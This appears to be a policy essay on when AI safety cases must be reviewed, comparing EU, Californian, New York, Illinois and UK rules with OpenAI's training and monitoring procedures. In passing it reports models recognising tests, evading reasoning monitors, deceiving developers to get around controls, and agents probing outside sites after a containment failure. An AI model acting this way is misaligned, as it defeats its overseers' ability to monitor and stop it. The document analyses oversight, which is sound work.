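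Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry contracted out the safety case and simply accepted the result. The contractor, the project team and the independent adviser could each assume that another had done the checking. Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In a 2013 speech, published by Judiciary UK as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that many of the recommendations were about clarifying responsibility and simplifying process.

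Responsibility is clear when people know what event forces a review, how soon the review must happen, who judges whether the safety case still holds, and what that person has the authority to stop. Current rules for AI models and automated vehicles differ greatly on these points.

### What the rules require

| Rule and status | What forces action | How fast | Who judges | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
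| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary, 2025) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for a model's risks is materially undermined | A reasonable time, plus an update every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can restrict the model's access to the market |
| EU AI Act, monitoring of high-risk systems (due from December 2027 or August 2028) | A serious incident, or monitoring data that reveal a breach | Usually 15 days to report an incident, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | The provider, then national authorities | Authorities can order a withdrawal or recall |
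| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A critical safety incident | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer, which reports to the state | Nothing, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours to report | The developer, which reports to the state | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
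| Illinois' SB 315 (from 2027, with audits from 2028) | The calendar | Once a year | An independent auditor | The audit alone stops nothing |
| UN and EU rules for automated vehicles (in force for some types of system) | Serious events in service | Prompt reports, plus periodic ones in the EU | The manufacturer, then the approval authority | The authority can withdraw its approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (full scheme planned for late 2027) | Signs that a vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its authorisation | Largely left to later regulations | The government | The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

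The EU code comes closest to the idea of counter-evidence. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a report on each model that poses "systemic risk", explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if that explanation stops being convincing, even if nobody has been hurt. A change in the model's abilities or uses can require an update, as can a near miss or a discovery that the original tests were invalid. For example, a developer would have a strong reason to revisit the report if it learned that its model had recognised most of its safety tests as tests.

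The code also calls for developers to give in advance the likely reasons a justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, commits the company to recording why each model's risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions can serve as triggers if they are specific enough. The framework contains at least one candidate, the ability to evade monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which is part of its second tier of loss-of-control risk. A safety argument that depends on such monitoring should lapse when a model reaches that tier. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

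The AI Act's duties bind these developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

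The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to plan how to collect performance data throughout a system's life, and use the data to check that the system still complies. If a sepsis model counted as high-risk, its supplier could not leave it to hospitals to find out whether the model worked. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and both the European Parliament and the member states backed those dates in 2026.

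The American state laws depend more on incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly involves death or injury, but it also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is the one case in which the law requires a report of a failed assumption before anyone has been harmed. New York's law covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law goes further than either. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor may therefore examine a company that has reported no incidents, which is useful because the company may have failed to notice them.

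Deadlines in these laws generally run from when the developer learns of an incident. One of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, and no deadline would have started in that time. The deadlines also apply only to reporting, so a developer could leave a faulty chatbot running and still comply with the reporting rule. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, and people hold 100 million conversations with it a day, it gives that advice 300 times within a 72-hour deadline and 1,500 times within a 15-day one.

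Vehicle regulators have stronger powers because a vehicle needs permission to operate. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, require manufacturers to look for safety-relevant gaps after sale and to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that makes a safety case part of the approval and adds monitoring in service. Under the British Act, the government will be able to suspend a vehicle's authorisation to drive itself. California used a comparable power when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

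No authority can fully recall a model once its developer has published its parameters, because anyone can keep a copy. A review triggered by an incident comes too late to withdraw such a model, so the assumptions need much stronger support before release. Other models also need this stronger support before release, which is the period when the law is weakest for them. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has deployed to the public, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

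### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI published guidelines for this earlier period in September 2026, after a containment failure led it to halt training of its latest models, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.) It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that OpenAI can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

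*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team first writes its safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Somebody else then looks for holes in the argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer.

The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check whether it is valid.

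Once training has begun, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. OpenAI must also immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness. A credible doubt is therefore enough under these guidelines to stop the work while people investigate, whereas the EU code requires a company to update a report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed.

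OpenAI had already set a similar default for its monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explains that the most serious alerts summon the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the shortest deadline in any of these schemes, and the default is right, because a tired team that can't work out what has happened should stop the run rather than let it continue until the evidence improves. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot.

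The individual vetoes are also a safeguard, though how much they add depends on the people. Suppose, for example, that each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. If they judge independently, at least one will object 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority will object only 50% of the time. But individual vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound safety cases, vetoes would stop about 27% of the runs with sound cases, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. A company that loses a quarter of its good runs to vetoes will soon tell reviewers it wants fewer of them. If all three respond to the same pressure, their judgements are no longer independent and much of the benefit disappears.

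There is reason to worry about this pressure at OpenAI. Months before its agents attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. A formal dissent report that requires an answer is a sensible remedy, since an executive can leave an email unanswered.

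Dissent reports work only if people are willing to write damaging ones. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissals from OpenAI have left former colleagues afraid to speak. All three were safety researchers there, and one co-led the safety cases programme. They say they followed the company's norms as these stood at the time, and describe the rules for working with outsiders as unclear. This is one side of an employment dispute. But employees judge what is safe to write partly by what they see happen to colleagues, so even a dismissal for good reasons could weaken dissent reports if the company doesn't explain what is allowed.

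### Whether developers should judge their own safety cases

Developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does, and this is the best reason to leave the judgement with them. California's SB 53 partly reflects this reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them. The report describes a dilemma for lawmakers. If they write detailed rules too soon, they may entrench methods that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, society stays exposed to serious risks. A law that makes companies produce evidence can help lawmakers write a better one later.

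Speed is another reason, since no outside inspector can understand an alert and stop a training run within 30 minutes. Developers do sometimes stop themselves. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company decided its unreleased model Astra presented such a risk and paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says its new security measures caused great cost and delay to research, which is evidence that commitments of this kind are not only for show.

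But a company that sets its own trigger can also change it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then weakened that language in February 2026. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a rule written for older models can become unworkable, but it is hard for outsiders to tell a justified revision from a convenient one. The same problem arises when a company raises the threshold on a safety indicator that keeps setting off an alarm.

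The company also decides when the danger has passed. After its September halt, OpenAI announced that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that mentions only its own confidence (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The British House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants governments to have final authority. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reports and any power to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies to cooperate with its tests. The committee objects that cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a new model, or any action when the institute and the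 company disagree about the model's safety.

The committee and the Carnegie group agree about verification but differ more over who sets the standard. In the Californian approach, companies propose practices and the state checks their claims about them. The committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and the first gap it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. This is a strong point, because knowing how a model works doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people should bear. However, a power to halt deployment in Britain would have limited reach because, as the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models.

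David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he resigned, wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The nuclear industry has inspectors with decades of experience of what a good safety case contains, and AI doesn't yet. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues urged governments to develop an "ecosystem" of third parties and to consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. The Carnegie group still thinks California needs to strengthen its own ecosystem.

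Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but the same small group of people moves between writing the rules, enforcing them and working for the companies the rules cover.

Some critics expect outside review to do harm. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes a scheme in which a company must halt development if third-party auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry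 on dangerously with the auditors' approval. He also objects that the scheme blocks only dangerous deployments. A company with poor security could have its research stolen without deploying anything, and a halt just before the danger point may, like braking at a cliff edge, come too late.

Westover's objection is convincing against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but much less so against one who checks facts. An auditor doesn't need a theory of alignment to establish whether a filter was switched on, whether an alert led to a pause, or whether anybody answered the dissent report. An auditor with access to the settings could have found in an afternoon that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors. To avoid giving the false reassurance he fears, auditors should publish exactly what they checked and decline to give an overall verdict.

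The dispute is easier to resolve if stopping and restarting are separate decisions. Only the developer can stop a run quickly, so the developer should have the duty to stop it, with a default that favours stopping. Restarting is less urgent, so outside reviewers have days to examine the new safeguards. By then the company has a strong commercial interest in finding them adequate, much as the Nimrod's owners had an interest in keeping it in service. Giving somebody else a say over the restart would check the developer's judgement when that interest is strongest, while still using its expertise when speed matters. Pauses would be longer, which might make a company hesitate to begin one, so the rules would also have to penalise a failure to stop.

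### Evidence that a duty works

Counting incident reports won't show whether these duties work. If the number doubles, models may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become better at noticing problems and more honest about them. Likewise, a year without reports may mean that there were no incidents, or that companies didn't notice them or didn't report them.

Dates are more informative, so for every failed assumption a regulator should record when it became false, when anyone at the company first had evidence of this, when the review began and when the company restricted the system. A long gap between the first two dates means that monitoring is poor. A long gap between the second and third means that people knew and nobody had to act, which a duty to act should prevent. The regulator should also record whether the same failure happens again, as it did with Waymo's cars and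 closed freeway lanes, because a quick response does little good if it addresses the wrong cause.

Real failures are too rare, and companies too reluctant to publicise them, for dates alone to show soon how promptly companies respond. Regulators could also run drills, with the agreement of a few of a company's leaders. They would give its staff realistic but harmless counter-evidence, such as a report that a monitor has stopped recording, and check whether the required pause follows in time. If a company passed ten drills out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. A hundred passes out of a hundred across the industry would raise that lower bound to 97%, if every company had the same true rate. Staff who suspect a drill may behave better than usual, so the drills need to be hard to tell from real alerts.

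Reviewers also need to be tested. Somebody could plant a serious flaw in some safety cases, leave others unchanged, and send them all to the people who write dissents, the leaders with vetoes and outside auditors. This would show how many flaws each group catches and how many sound arguments it rejects. Without such a test, a company that had trained 50 models without a veto could not show whether its safety cases were good or its reviewers were reluctant to object.

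Companies that have a duty will be hard to compare with companies that don't, because the same few developers fall under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The best opportunity to test self-assessment will probably come in 2028, when the first Illinois audits can be compared with the companies' own reports from 2027. If auditors who are good at finding planted flaws find little that the companies had missed or left out, there will be a good argument for leaving most of the judgement with developers. If they find monitors that weren't running, alerts that nobody answered, or assumptions that staff knew to be false, self-assessment will have failed, and regulators will need the power to stop a system until its safety case is repaired.
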